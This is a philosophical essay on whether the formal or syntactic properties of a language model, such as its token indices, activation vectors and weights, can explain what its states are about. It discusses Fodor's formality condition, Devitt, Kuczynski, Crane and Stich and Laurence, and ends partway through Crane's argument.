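# Can formal or syntactic properties explain what the states of an AI system are about?

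## What intentionality is and what a naturalistic account must deliver

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris, a fear of spiders and a hope for rain all have it. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, which suggests a mind aiming at an object. Intentionality is broader than having an intention, since intending to catch a train is just one of many mental states that have it.

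Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he held that every mental phenomenon has an object and that no physical phenomenon has anything similar. On that view, no science of physical things could explain aboutness. Philosophers who want a naturalistic account think Brentano was wrong about the physical world, and they try to explain what a state is about without appealing to meaning.

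An AI system's form, meaning the structure of its symbols, vectors (lists of numbers) and computations, is an appealing place to start explaining what its states are about, because engineers can inspect it. Whether form can explain this depends on what needs explaining and what counts as an explanation.

### One content, three vehicles

Suppose Nadia believes that Paris is north of Lyon. A map of France on her wall has a dot marked "Paris" above a dot marked "Lyon". A language model on her laptop, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, has just answered her question with the sentence "Paris is north of Lyon."

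The content of all three, or what they "say" in a loose sense, is that Paris is north of Lyon. The name and the dot each pick out a particular city, a relation called reference. Meaning, reference and truth are all semantic properties. The physical or computational state that carries a content is its vehicle, and the vehicles here have almost nothing in common. One is a state of Nadia's brain and another is ink on paper. Content need not take the form of sentences. A map can be true or false as a whole, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests specifying what map-like states represent as spatial structures or as sets of possible worlds.

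The model has two candidate vehicles, the words on the screen and the internal numbers that produced them. The internal numbers matter most here. AI researchers often call any internal pattern of activity a "representation", but Chalmers keeps the word for patterns that stand for something in the world, as some pattern in a network might stand for Paris. Calling a pattern a representation in the researchers' sense therefore leaves open whether it stands for anything.

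Researchers disagree about whether even a model's outputs mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intentions, including ones the speaker could not put into words, and that model outputs are meaningless because models lack such intentions. On this view, when Nadia talks about Paris, her intention settles that she means the city in France and not the one in Texas. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, to whom the paper responds, think a very slight intention may be enough, roughly an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that a model cannot have it.

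The map is easier to explain. It is about France because people drew it and read it that way. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that its aboutness comes from the minds and practices of the people who use it. Nobody has to read Nadia's brain for her belief to be about Paris. Philosophers therefore credit beliefs with original intentionality, aboutness that a state has in its own right. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which applies the distinction to language models and calls original intentionality "intrinsic", gives the example of someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks that a dog is there. The thought has its content for the thinker, regardless of how anyone else interprets it. The paper leaves open what such intentionality consists in and allows that a physical thing could have it.

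Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, uses a thermometer to give the standard argument for original intentionality. The thermometer's column means 10 degrees because a user reads it that way. If the user's own thought had content only because somebody interpreted it, that interpreter's thought would need a further interpreter, and so on without end. So it seems that some states must have content without anyone interpreting them. Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between original and derived intentionality, on the ground that human intentionality is itself a product of natural selection. Even if the regress argument works, it shows only that interpretation has to stop somewhere, not that it stops only in brains.

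If the model's states are about Paris only in the way a map is, we have to explain their content by how people use or interpret them. The more ambitious claim is that some state inside the model is about Paris in its own right.

### What any account has to explain

Most relations hold only between things that exist. Paris, for example, cannot be north of a city that does not exist. But Nadia can think about Atlantis, and a map can show an imaginary island. Brentano called mental reference only "quasi-relational" because the thinker has to exist but the thing thought of does not. Real objects raise a milder form of the difficulty, since Nadia can think about dinosaurs, which are extinct, or about the number seven, which has no location.

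True denials of existence make the problem worse. "Pegasus does not exist" is true, yet there is no Pegasus for it to be about. In 1905 Bertrand Russell proposed that the name abbreviates a description, such as "the winged horse". On his analysis, "the F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that thing is G.

∃x[Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx]

On Russell's analysis, to deny that Pegasus exists is to deny that exactly one thing is a winged horse, so the sentence doesn't have to be about a nonexistent object. Alexius Meinong instead accepted objects that do not exist, which few naturalists want to do because the natural sciences have no place for them. Russell's analysis avoids such objects, but an account of content still has to explain how the predicate "is a winged horse" gets its meaning.

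States can also be wrong. Nadia might have believed that Lyon is north of Paris, and a careless printer might have swapped the dots. Misrepresentation of this kind is surprisingly hard to account for. Suppose a symbol in the mind means whatever causes it. On a dark night a cow causes Nadia's symbol for horses, and intuitively she has made a mistake. But cows are now among the symbol's causes, so on this proposal it means "horse or cow" and she is right. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* shows that the proposal cannot account for any error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

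The same difficulty arises for the laptop. Suppose the model outputs "Lyon is north of Paris." The hardware worked, and every multiplication may have been correct. The sentence is false only given what it means, so it must be judged by a different standard of correctness from the one used to check a calculation, and that standard has to come from somewhere. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat the capacity to be incorrect as what separates a genuine representation from a mere effect of some cause.

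A naturalistic account must also explain how someone can think of one thing in two ways without realizing it. Nadia knows that Lyon holds a festival of lights, so she takes "the City of Light" for a nickname of Lyon, when it is a nickname of Paris. She believes that Paris is north of Lyon but denies that the City of Light is, and she is not irrational, because she doesn't know that they are the same city. Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle with two names for Venus, concluded that an expression has a sense, a way of presenting its object, as well as a reference. In *Information and Content*, Cohen requires a theory to distinguish contents even when the things they concern necessarily go together. Defenders of direct reference reject Frege's conclusion. They hold that a name contributes the object itself to the content, so they must explain Nadia's two attitudes in another way.

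Ryder adds that a theory should not imply that people are usually wildly wrong about what they and others think. Declaring that all thoughts mean that Bozo is a clown would "solve" every problem above, but nobody would accept it. This test is weaker for language models, because people disagree about whether their states have any content.

### Fodor's demand

Jerry Fodor expected physicists' completed list of basic properties to include spin and charge but not aboutness. He concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he therefore required a theory to state sufficient conditions for one thing's being about another without using semantic or intentional terms. Horst (2002), in *Evolutionary Explanation and Consciousness*, quotes this requirement as a statement of the ground rules.

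The restriction on terms rules out circular explanations. "The dot refers to Paris because the mapmaker meant it to" is true, but it fails as a naturalistic account because it explains the dot's content by the content of the mapmaker's intention. As Cohen states the restriction, an account can't appeal to truth, satisfaction, believing that something is so, or anything else whose place in nature is equally in doubt. Laws, properties and numbers are allowed. A purely mathematical description of a machine therefore meets this requirement, though it may fail other requirements.

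Fodor asked for a sufficient condition, one that guarantees that one thing is about another, but not for a necessary one. A successful theory could therefore describe a single way for this to happen and allow for others, so a theory that fits brains might not fit machines.

Boghossian explains why a naturalistic theory should give sufficient conditions for intentionality. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. If intentional properties supervene on physical ones, every intentional property has some physical property that guarantees it. It seems baffling that an arrangement of molecules could guarantee a belief that one composer was better than another. A naturalistic theory removes the bafflement by identifying a property that is plainly physical and recognizably sufficient for aboutness. The sufficiency has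 to be recognizable because the physical facts about Nadia and her surroundings might well guarantee that she believes Paris is north of Lyon, yet a complete list of those facts wouldn't show a reader why.

Boghossian also thinks that Fodor's demand rests on a premise nobody has argued for. Anyone who understands moral concepts sees that two cases alike in every other respect cannot differ morally, but reflecting on the concept of belief does not similarly show that two physically identical cases must involve the same beliefs. Aboutness may be real even if nothing else underlies it. Horst, for different reasons, doubts that "naturalism" names one doctrine. Some use the word to claim that physical facts determine the mental ones, others to claim that science can explain the mental. An account that fails Fodor's test has therefore failed to explain content in a certain way, but this does not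 show that the content is unreal. The test is still useful to people who reject Fodor's motive, since on anyone's view an account that assumes content does not explain it.

An account can also fail by saying what symbols mean without explaining why they mean it. The philosopher David Lewis insisted in 1970 on separating what the symbols of a language mean from the facts that give them those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* compares the first task to writing down the rules of table manners abroad, as an anthropologist might, and the second to finding out how a group comes to be subject to those rules and no others. A semantic theory assigns meanings to symbols, while Fodor was asking for a metasemantic theory, which explains why the symbols have those meanings.

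The legend on Nadia's map is a small semantic theory, on which dots stand for cities and up stands for north. It doesn't explain why the dots have that meaning. Chalmers draws the same distinction, between semantics and metasemantics, for minds and machines. Saying that a certain neuron represents edges is semantics, and adding that it does so in virtue of its causal connections with edges is metasemantics. Similarly, someone could pair every pattern in a language model with a correct English gloss and still not know what makes the glosses correct. The facts that make them correct would be the ground of the content.

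### What a language model contains

The candidates for that ground are easier to see concretely in a small model with published dimensions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments on such a model, which follows the OLMo-2 design and has 1.48 billion adjustable numbers. Suppose Nadia types "Paris is north of" into it.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. This model's vocabulary has 100,278 entries. The number for "Paris" is only an index, and a different numbering would have worked just as well.

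The model then looks the index up in a table and finds an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. The embeddings go through 16 layers. At each layer, and for each token, the model mixes in numbers from other tokens, giving some more weight than others (a step called attention), and then multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function. The result is a new list of 2,048 numbers, called an activation. The list for "north" therefore depends on "Paris" having appeared earlier in the text. If each of Nadia's four words is one token, the layers produce 64 such lists, or 131,072 numbers.

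From the final list for the last token the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(next token | "Paris", "is", "north", "of")

A program picks a likely token, perhaps "Lyon", adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the token after that.

The layers multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, which nobody sets by hand. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the model receives passages that people wrote and computes probabilities for each next token. A standard measure of its error, called the loss, is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, over a body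 of text that often runs to trillions of words.

As Millière and Buckner explain, a pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions, so developers train it further, first on sample conversations and then with feedback on its own answers. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe two sources of feedback: a "reward model", whose scores are a cheap substitute for human preferences, and automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The effect can be large. The slides cite a 2022 study in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this kind of training to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and only pretraining. Still, the feedback changes the values of the model's weights without adding a new kind of component.

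Size doesn't either. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, lists of 7,168 numbers and 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for any one token. In *microgpt*, Karpathy trains and runs a tiny model of the same general type in 200 lines of Python, and remarks that everything else is efficiency. The computation requires only looking up, multiplying, adding, comparing and drawing a random number, so Nadia could do it by hand if she had enough paper and lived long enough.

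Even a complete low-level description of a model as arithmetic does not rule out other true descriptions of it. A neuroscientist could describe Nadia's brain as ions crossing membranes, and her belief would still be about Paris. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar mistake, the "redescription fallacy", which is the inference from a training objective of next-token prediction to the claim that a model does nothing except predict tokens.

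The arithmetical description still leaves something to explain, because it mentions indices, lists, weights and operations but not cities or compass directions. Can facts about these things alone ground content, so that a state of the model is about Paris because of them? If not, can they be part of the ground, together with facts of some other kind?

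## What "formal" means and the ways form can be independent of meaning

The arithmetic a language model performs can be described without mentioning Paris or anything else the model's states might be about. Fodor made a similar claim about people in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980). He took thinking to be computation over mental representations, which are something like sentences in the head, and he held that "mental processes have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of them. He called this the formality condition. Philosophers have disagreed about what "formal" means in the paper.

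### How a mechanical process can preserve truth

The condition looks wrong at first, since people's thoughts seem to follow one another because of what they mean. Nadia believes that her keys are at home or at work, remembers that they are not at work, and concludes that they are at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that it is hard to see how a purely causal process could respect meaning in this way. A part of the brain that understood the symbols could do it, but explaining its understanding would require another interpreter, and so on without end.

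Logic and computing together suggested how meaning could be connected to causes. The mathematician David Hilbert treated formalized reasoning as a game with symbols, in which the rules refer only to the symbols' syntax. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out rote procedures of this sort. Formalization connects meaning to syntax, which computation then connects to causes.

The usual example is modus ponens, the inference from "if X then Y" and "X" to "Y". Suppose a program's memory holds two lines of text:

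- if Paris is north of Lyon then Lyon is south of Paris
- Paris is north of Lyon

The program looks for a line that begins with "if". It labels the characters between "if" and "then" as X, and the characters after "then" as Y. Next, it checks whether another line matches X character for character. If one does, it writes Y on a new line, which here is "Lyon is south of Paris". With "if blick then dax" and "blick" in memory, it would write "dax" the same way.

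Logicians count "if X then Y" as false in only one case, the one in which X is true and Y is false:

| X | Y | if X then Y |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Both stored lines are true only in the first row, and Y is also true there. So the program never derives a falsehood from truths, although its instructions don't mention truth.

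That guarantee also depends on what "if" and "then" mean. Some people might use "if X then Y" to mean what English speakers mean by "X or Y". Suppose they store "Paris is north of Lyon" and "if Paris is north of Lyon then Lyon is north of Paris". Both are true as they use them. The program runs exactly as before, because it depends only on the shapes of the symbols, and it writes "Lyon is north of Paris", which is false.

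The computational theory was therefore less ambitious than people sometimes suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's main proponents (Hilary Putnam, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn) never held that syntax explains meaning. They assumed that symbols already have meanings, and wanted to show that reasoning could respect those meanings and still be a physical process. Even this project has limits, because Gödel's incompleteness proof shows that formal rules cannot capture all of mathematics.

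Fodor imagined a machine that answers a question about baseball by typing that Robin Roberts won 28 games. A programmer may take the output to be about Roberts, but the computation would run the same way if nobody did. Fodor's own thoughts about Roberts, however, are about a particular man, and he supposed that this must be because of how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world.

### Shape and role

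Fodor called an operation formal if one can specify it without mentioning semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. He admitted that this is not a proper definition, because nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, so he left the notion "intuitive and metaphoric" and said that formal operations apply to something like the shapes of symbols. He distinguished "formal" from "syntactic", because rotating a mental image could be a formal operation although an image has no obvious syntax. He also distinguished it from "mechanical", in the sense of following fully explicit rules.

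Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, thinks that cognitive scientists have confused themselves by using "formal", "syntactic" and "nonsemantic" as rough synonyms. He reserves "formal" for intrinsic and fairly brute physical properties, such as the shape of the first mark in the written formula "Fa" or the pattern of on-off switches that makes up a symbol in a computer. A representation's syntactic properties depend on its role among the other representations in its system. "Ron" is a noun and "loves" is a two-place predicate because of how they combine with other words, so examining the ink alone would not reveal these properties.

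Syntactic and physical properties can vary separately. A spoken sentence and its written version have the same syntax but almost nothing physical in common. Conversely, two printed copies of "Dad is cooking" can be physically identical but differ in syntactic structure, for example if one means that Dad is preparing food and the other that he is being cooked.

Devitt then separates syntax from what he calls narrow meaning, which depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. Wide meaning, like reference and truth, also depends on the thinker's surroundings. A sentence's narrow meaning consists of its syntax and the meanings of its words. In the narrow sense, a mental symbol means *echidna* and not *platypus* mostly because echidna-like sensory inputs cause it. That relation isn't syntactic, because it holds between a symbol and something other than symbols.

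Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, draws a similar distinction between an expression's syntactic form and its "morphological" form, which is its physical shape. He argues that shape puts no limit on syntax, because for any mark and any syntactic structure, some possible language gives the mark that structure. In one of his invented languages, the marks "Snow is white" express a long conditional about Adam Smith and the democratization of South America. A process driven by shape is therefore not necessarily driven by syntax, and he thinks the argument that thinking is computing owes much of its appeal to conflating the two.

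Devitt defines syntax by relations among representations, with no mention of meaning, while Kuczynski considers it an aspect of meaning. "If Fred is an elephant, then Fred is either an elephant or a chipmunk" is a truth of logic, but only because "or" means what it does. If "or" meant "and", the same marks would no longer express a logical truth. "Fred" also has to mean the right sort of thing, since the sentence would be nonsense if the word meant "rabbit".

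Kuczynski's examples show that a person needs to know some meanings to recognize a truth of logic. It is less clear that they apply to a machine that follows a syntactic rule, since the modus ponens program writes the right line without recognizing anything. He would answer that the program does not infer anything, because inferring requires a grasp of how one claim supports another. He may be right about inference, but the roles symbols play could still be independent of meaning even if nobody could reason with the symbols without understanding them. Tim Crane also argues, for different reasons, that syntax needs semantics.

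Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes more senses of "formal". William Rapaport's notes on Smith's 2002 essay, the University at Buffalo's *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (2010), list five. A thing may be formal in being

- antisemantic, so that its syntax is independent of its semantics;
- syntactic, as a proof is when it relies only on matching and manipulating symbols;
- determinate, or free of vagueness, as digital states are;
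- mathematical;
- open to an "analytic method", which Rapaport tentatively links to Herbert Simon's way of dividing complex systems into parts and those parts into smaller ones.

A language model is mathematical and its digital states are determinate, but it doesn't follow that the model is antisemantic. A bank balance is an exact number that obeys the laws of arithmetic, and it is also the amount a bank owes somebody.

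Smith denies that computation is formal in any of the five senses. Real computers take input from the world and act in it, and some of their internal symbols refer to other internal symbols. A memory address, for instance, refers to a location in the same machine, and the circuit that uses the address reads that same location, so what the address refers to matches what it causes the circuit to read. Still, an engineer could describe every step of the circuit's operation without using the word "refers". Smith's observation is a good reason not to assume that meaning and mechanism are always unrelated, but it does not show that the mechanism needs meaning in order to run.

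### Three readings of the formality condition

These distinctions affect what the formality condition means. In 1983 Stephen Stich proposed a syntactic theory of the mind. As Devitt describes it, the theory maps beliefs and other cognitive states onto abstract syntactic objects, and uses the syntax of those objects to describe how the states affect one another and how they connect with stimuli and behavior. On this theory, psychology does not need content. The formality condition sounds like the same view, but Fodor insisted that psychological laws do refer to content, and Stich asked how Fodor could hold both positions.

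Fodor replied that Stich had missed a difference of level. Tall parents tend to have tall children, and the mechanism behind this regularity involves genes, not tallness. Likewise, he thought, laws about content could hold because of mechanisms that operate on syntax. Devitt finds three separate claims in the dispute:

- **Syntactic psychology:** the laws of mental processes mention only syntactic properties of representations.
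- **Syntactic implementation:** the laws mention properties that only syntactic properties implement, in the way that genes implement the tendency to be tall.
- **Formal implementation:** the laws mention properties that only formal properties, such as shapes or patterns of switches, implement.

He dismisses a fourth possibility, that psychological laws are stated in terms of the physical shapes of representations, because he thinks describing thoughts that way is not psychology.

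Devitt accepts syntactic psychology only for mental processes that lead from one thought to another. His example is the law that someone who believes a conditional and its antecedent (the part after "if") tends to infer its consequent (the part after "then"). Whether something is a conditional, an antecedent or a consequent depends on its role. Such laws need not describe good reasoning. People are bad at modus tollens, which goes from "if X then Y" and "not Y" to "not X", and a law that they tend not to draw this inference would be just as syntactic.

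But psychology also covers the steps from sensory input to thought and from thought to behavior. When the sight of Maggie leads to a thought about Maggie, the input is not a representation, so it has no syntactic relations to anything. Laws for these steps must cover relations between representations and other things. Syntactic implementation fails for the same reason, since no symbol denotes Maggie just by how it relates to other symbols. Formal implementation, read strictly, fails too, though a physicalist could repair it by adding the physical properties of whatever the symbols are connected to.

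Much of this follows from Devitt's definition of "syntactic", which excludes the outside world. Fodor could say that the input steps lead from physically described light to syntactically described thoughts, and that content enters only at a higher level. Devitt answers that a law of that sort links the physical level to the psychological one, so it cannot belong to a separate level of mental processes in between. This part of the disagreement is about how to count levels. Either way, explaining how symbols lead to other symbols does not explain how any of them connects to Maggie.

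### Form and syntax in a language model

Devitt wrote long before language models, but his definitions apply to them without much trouble. In the small model whose activations are lists of 2,048 numbers, the formal properties of an activation are the values of its entries and anything that follows from those values alone, such as the length of the vector. Devitt also counts a relation as formal when it holds because of the intrinsic properties of the two things. The angle θ between the embeddings for "Paris" and "Lyon" is therefore a formal relation:

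cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the two lists, u · v is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and |u| and |v| are their lengths as vectors.

An activation's syntactic properties are its role in the network, that is, which earlier activations produce it and which later ones it helps produce. The weights largely determine that role, so the same list of numbers can play different roles in different places. For example, the list (3, 1) is formally the same wherever it occurs, but its effects depend on the weights applied to it. A layer that multiplies the entries by the weights 2 and 5 and adds the results gets 2×3 + 5×1 = 11, while a layer with the weights 1 and −1 gets 2.

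Conversely, activations can change their formal properties and keep their roles, much as a sentence does when someone reads it aloud. If we reorder the list as (1, 3) and the first pair of weights as 5 and 2, the result is still 5×1 + 2×3 = 11. An engineer could likewise shuffle the 2,048 positions throughout the real model, reorder the weights to match, and get the same probabilities for every next token, apart from rounding.

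Strictly speaking, Devitt's formal properties are more basic than numbers. A chip holds patterns of charge, and engineers can store the same number as a 16-bit or 32-bit pattern. So calling a numerical value a formal property already groups some physically different patterns together.

It also matters which system a syntactic property belongs to. "Paris" is a noun because of its role among English words. The activation that the model computes for "Paris" has a role among the model's other activations, and researchers would have to find out whether that role resembles a noun's. Some facts about the model are neither formal nor syntactic because they concern where its training text came from. For example, the people who wrote that text had often been to Paris.

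A model that handles only text is hard to place in Devitt's division of mental processes, because both its inputs and its outputs are tokens. If those tokens count as representations within its system, then every step leads from representations to representations, and Devitt's syntactic laws could in principle cover everything the model does. But the model would then lack the perceptual links that help give a person's symbol the narrow meaning *echidna*. If the typed tokens instead count as inputs from outside, the model has input links, but they run from the word "echidna" and not from the animal. A model that also receives camera images is closer to the human case.

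### Five kinds of independence

When someone says that form is independent of meaning, they could have any of these in mind:

- **Conceptual independence:** one can specify and understand the property without semantic terms.
- **Independence in individuation:** whether two states share the property does not depend on what they mean.
- **Causal independence:** a process runs in the same way whatever its states mean.
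- **Modal independence:** the property could stay the same while the meaning varied.
- **Independence of discovery:** one can find the property without knowing or assuming what the states mean.

Fodor, Devitt and Horst between them rely on the first four. None of them sets out the whole list, and the labels and grouping are not theirs. The fifth does not come from any particular philosopher.

Fodor asks for conceptual independence when he defines formal operations as those one can specify without semantic vocabulary. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, also demands something close to independence in individuation. The properties that explain intentionality must neither be intentional nor presuppose intentional properties. His example is conventions. A convention is not about anything in the way a belief is, but arguably it can exist only among creatures with beliefs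 and intentions. Suppose a round dot on one of Nadia's maps and a square dot on another count as the same symbol because both follow a single convention. That description contains no semantic term, but whether the dots follow the same convention may well depend on what the mapmakers meant by them.

Devitt's definition of syntax implies that syntax is individuated independently of meaning, since it makes a representation's relations to things outside the system irrelevant. Kuczynski denies this, though neither doubts that shape is individuated independently of meaning.

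The formality condition is a claim of causal independence. Fodor's example is Terry Winograd's program from the early 1970s, which discussed a small world of blocks in something like English, arranged the blocks on request and reported where they were. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had set up the machine's memory as it would be if they did. Fodor compared the program to a computer dreaming that it was a robot, and remarked that all of its beliefs were false and that this made no difference to it.

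Fodor illustrates modal independence with Sam and Misha, each of whom thinks "I'm ill." The two thoughts can be formally identical while one is true and the other false. Fodor adds that they would be different thoughts even if everything in the two heads were the same. He still wants to classify them together for some purposes, because Sam and Misha will behave alike, and he recommends keeping both a formal classification and a partly semantic one. Two copies of a language model raise the same issue. Suppose one runs in Paris and the other in Lyon, and both produce "It is raining here" by identical calculations. If the sentences mean anything, one could be true and the other false.

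Words like "I" and "here" are supposed to change reference with the speaker or place, so these cases show only that form does not fix everything about content. They do not show that a state about Paris could keep its form and be about another city. Reinterpretation arguments are meant to establish that stronger claim by keeping a system's form the same and reassigning what its symbols stand for.

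Some formal properties can be discovered without knowing what a message or state means. A codebreaker, for example, can count how often each letter occurs in an enemy message without understanding it. A researcher who finds a pattern of activation by feeding a model sentences about Paris, however, has relied on meaning to find it. The pattern may still be a set of numbers that we can specify without mentioning Paris, so a property can be conceptually independent of meaning even if people needed meaning to discover it.

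### Which kinds a naturalistic account needs

A naturalistic account tries to explain content in terms of a set of facts, called the base. To avoid circularity, the base must be conceptually independent of meaning. Its states must also be individuated without appeal to meaning. Otherwise an account could avoid every semantic word and still rely on meaning to decide which states are of the same type.

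Modal independence works the other way. A full ground has to settle content, so content must supervene on the base. If B(x) is everything the base includes about a state x, and M(x) is the content of x, then for all possible states x and y:

B(x) = B(y) ⇒ M(x) = M(y)

A base is modally independent of meaning when it fails this condition. An argument that form is "independent of meaning" can therefore support or refute a formal account of content, depending on which kind of independence it establishes. A base that fails the condition might still be part of the ground. For example, the form of Sam's thought does not settle that the thought is about Sam, but its form together with the fact that Sam is thinking it might.

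Causal independence doesn't settle either question. Molecules in a gas collide according to their masses and velocities, and the collisions can be described without mentioning temperature. Yet the temperature cannot change while all the molecular motions stay the same. The ink on Nadia's map keeps its shape because of its chemistry, which can be described without mentioning cities, but the same dots could have stood for wells. Neither process causally depends on the higher-level property, but only the first determines it. So it would be a mistake to read "whatever its states mean" as granting that the meaning could change while the process stayed the same. Causal independence doesn't rule out circularity either, since someone could take a calculator that runs entirely on voltages and classify its states by the numbers they stand for.

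An account also does not need independence of discovery. Chemists had to start with samples that people already called water, but the fact that water is H₂O does not depend on the word. Where researchers relied on meaning still affects what their evidence shows. If they sorted a model's activations by topic, they cannot cite the result as evidence that form alone reveals content.

By these standards, the numerical values inside a language model are an acceptable starting point, because we can specify and compare them without asking what they mean. The roles of its activations are equally acceptable if Devitt is right about syntax, but not if Kuczynski is right. Whether either the values or the roles are enough to determine content is a separate question.

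Passing these tests would not by itself make an account explanatory. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, point out how easily one can literally satisfy Fodor's request for sufficient conditions in nonsemantic terms. If something is Laurence's most recent utterance of "Madonna is daring", then it is about Madonna. This statement is true and its condition contains no semantic term, but it explains nothing. The example fails the modal test, because the same sounds could have been about someone else. Other true conditions might pass all the tests and be no more enlightening.

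Horst distinguishes two projects to show what is missing. Strong naturalization would explain intentionality the way statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. On his account, someone who understood only mechanics and mathematics could derive the laws of heat without extra laws connecting mechanics to heat. Weak naturalization identifies the mechanisms that go with mental states but leaves the nature of the connection open. Descartes pioneered the weak project, and Horst thinks even Berkeley could have endorsed it, though neither believed that matter explains mind. Finding that a certain pattern appears in a model whenever the text concerns Paris would count as weak naturalization.

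Horst also applies the distinction to ordinary computers. A machine's physical properties guarantee that more than one description of it as a computer is correct. Horst argues that these properties don't explain what the machine's symbols mean, because meaning also depends on conventions.

His strong standard may be too strict. Stich and Laurence note that philosophers have almost never managed to define one concept in terms of others, and that "paint" and "pig" have been as hard to define as "knowledge". If explaining content required deriving it from nonsemantic concepts alone, then neither content nor most of what people talk about could be explained. The alternative is to explain content through an identity like the one between water and H₂O, which has to be discovered by investigation. Boghossian's demand that a sufficient condition be recognizably sufficient is somewhere between these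 standards, because it rules out bare correlation but doesn't require a definition.

Stich and Laurence mainly argue against the fear that content would be unreal if nobody could naturalize it. Fodor expressed this fear, and they think it rests on confusion about what naturalizing is. The fear makes sense only if there is a reading of "naturalize" on which failure is both plausible and disastrous. They go through the candidates and find none that meets both conditions.

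The most relevant candidate here is the requirement that content supervene on a thing's current internal physical properties. Stich and Laurence agree that it does not. An atom-for-atom duplicate of George Bush who lived far away, beside a duplicate of Mikhail Gorbachev, would have beliefs about the duplicate Gorbachev and none about the original. But a perfect copy of a $100 bill is not a real $100 bill either, because the Treasury did not make it, and nobody concludes from this that real ones don't exist. Including all physical properties, meaning those that laws of physics might mention, makes no difference, because such laws are unlikely to mention the Treasury or Gorbachev.

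Stich and Laurence then widen the base to every property that is neither semantic nor intentional, including location and history. It would be a disaster if intentional properties failed to supervene on this base, but that is no longer plausible. Two things in the same world that shared all of those properties would be one thing, and one thing cannot both have a certain content and lack it. Stich and Laurence also compare whole possible worlds. They say it seems logically possible for a world to match the actual one in every nonintentional respect while its trees had beliefs. But that possibility would not show that people's beliefs in this world are unreal.

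They concede that someone might still find a reading that justifies the alarm. Their argument weakens the inference from "form does not settle what this state is about" to "this state is not about anything", for a language model as much as for a person, but it does not show that the model's states have content. The comparison with money also makes the problem look slightly easier than it is, because everyone knows that a perfect copy of a bill lacks the right origin, while there is no such agreement about what a state needs, besides its form, to be about Paris.

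## Whether syntax can be identified without meaning

An account that explains content by syntax needs syntactic facts that do not depend on content. Devitt seems to supply them by defining syntax in terms of how representations relate to one another. But Crane (1990) argues in *The Language of Thought* that nothing in the head could have syntax unless it also had meaning. If the same holds for AI systems, a purely syntactic explanation of content is probably circular.

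### What picks out the syntactic properties

Crane was responding to Stich's syntactic theory of the mind, which leaves content out of psychology. Crane argues that if there are sentences in the head, they have meanings as well as syntax, but he doesn't try to prove that there are any.

He starts from Fodor's remark that being syntactic is a way of not being semantic, and it is only one such way. The ink of a printed sentence has chemical properties that are not part of its syntax, and a chemist can describe them without knowing what the sentence means. This step is hard to dispute, and it applies to language models too. The chip that stores an activation has a temperature, which is neither semantic nor syntactic. Anyone who says that a model has syntax must therefore say which of its nonsemantic properties are syntactic.

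A sentence's syntax cannot be identified by its shape alone. Like Devitt, Crane points out that sentences with different shapes can have the same syntax and that one printed sentence can have two syntactic structures. But he thinks that thoughts cannot be ambiguous. An ambiguous sentence is one that could express two thoughts, so an ambiguous thought would need further thoughts to settle what it meant. He concludes that within one person's head, sentences with the same shape must have the same syntax.

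That conclusion looks too strong. Even if every whole thought has a single structure, the same neural pattern might play different roles in different parts of the brain, as the same list of numbers can in different layers of a network. But for his main argument, Crane needs only the weaker point that some aspects of a symbol's shape have nothing to do with its syntax.

In *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, Figdor (2008) observes that philosophers use "syntax" both for the physical properties of symbols and for their functional roles. The physical properties produce the symbols' effects, and we use the roles to identify which physical properties matter, so an account of syntax needs to explain why some causal roles count as syntactic and others don't.

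Crane answers that syntactic roles are the ones that go with content. Suppose Alf believes that eggs are poisonous and that this is an egg, and he wants to avoid eating poisonous things. Together these states cause him to intend not to eat it. On Fodor's theory, they can do so because the shared contents, *egg* and *poisonous*, correspond to shared physical features of the sentences in Alf's head. Those features are syntactic because they enable the sentences to take part in inference and cause intentional behavior.

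Stich cannot say this, and Crane considers two things he might say instead. The first copies everyday psychology but leaves out the content. Alf has "B-states" and "D-states" instead of beliefs and desires, each paired with an uninterpreted string of symbols, and they cause him to eat or avoid the egg as before. Crane agrees that Alf can be redescribed this way. But the redescription doesn't show that the states lack meaning, because Fodor also thought that one could describe the mechanism of thought without mentioning meaning. Similarly, linguists who study grammar separately from meaning still assume that the language means something. Crane uses "descriptive independence" to mean that syntax can be described without mentioning meaning, and "conceptual independence" for the stronger idea that the sentences could have syntax without having any meaning.

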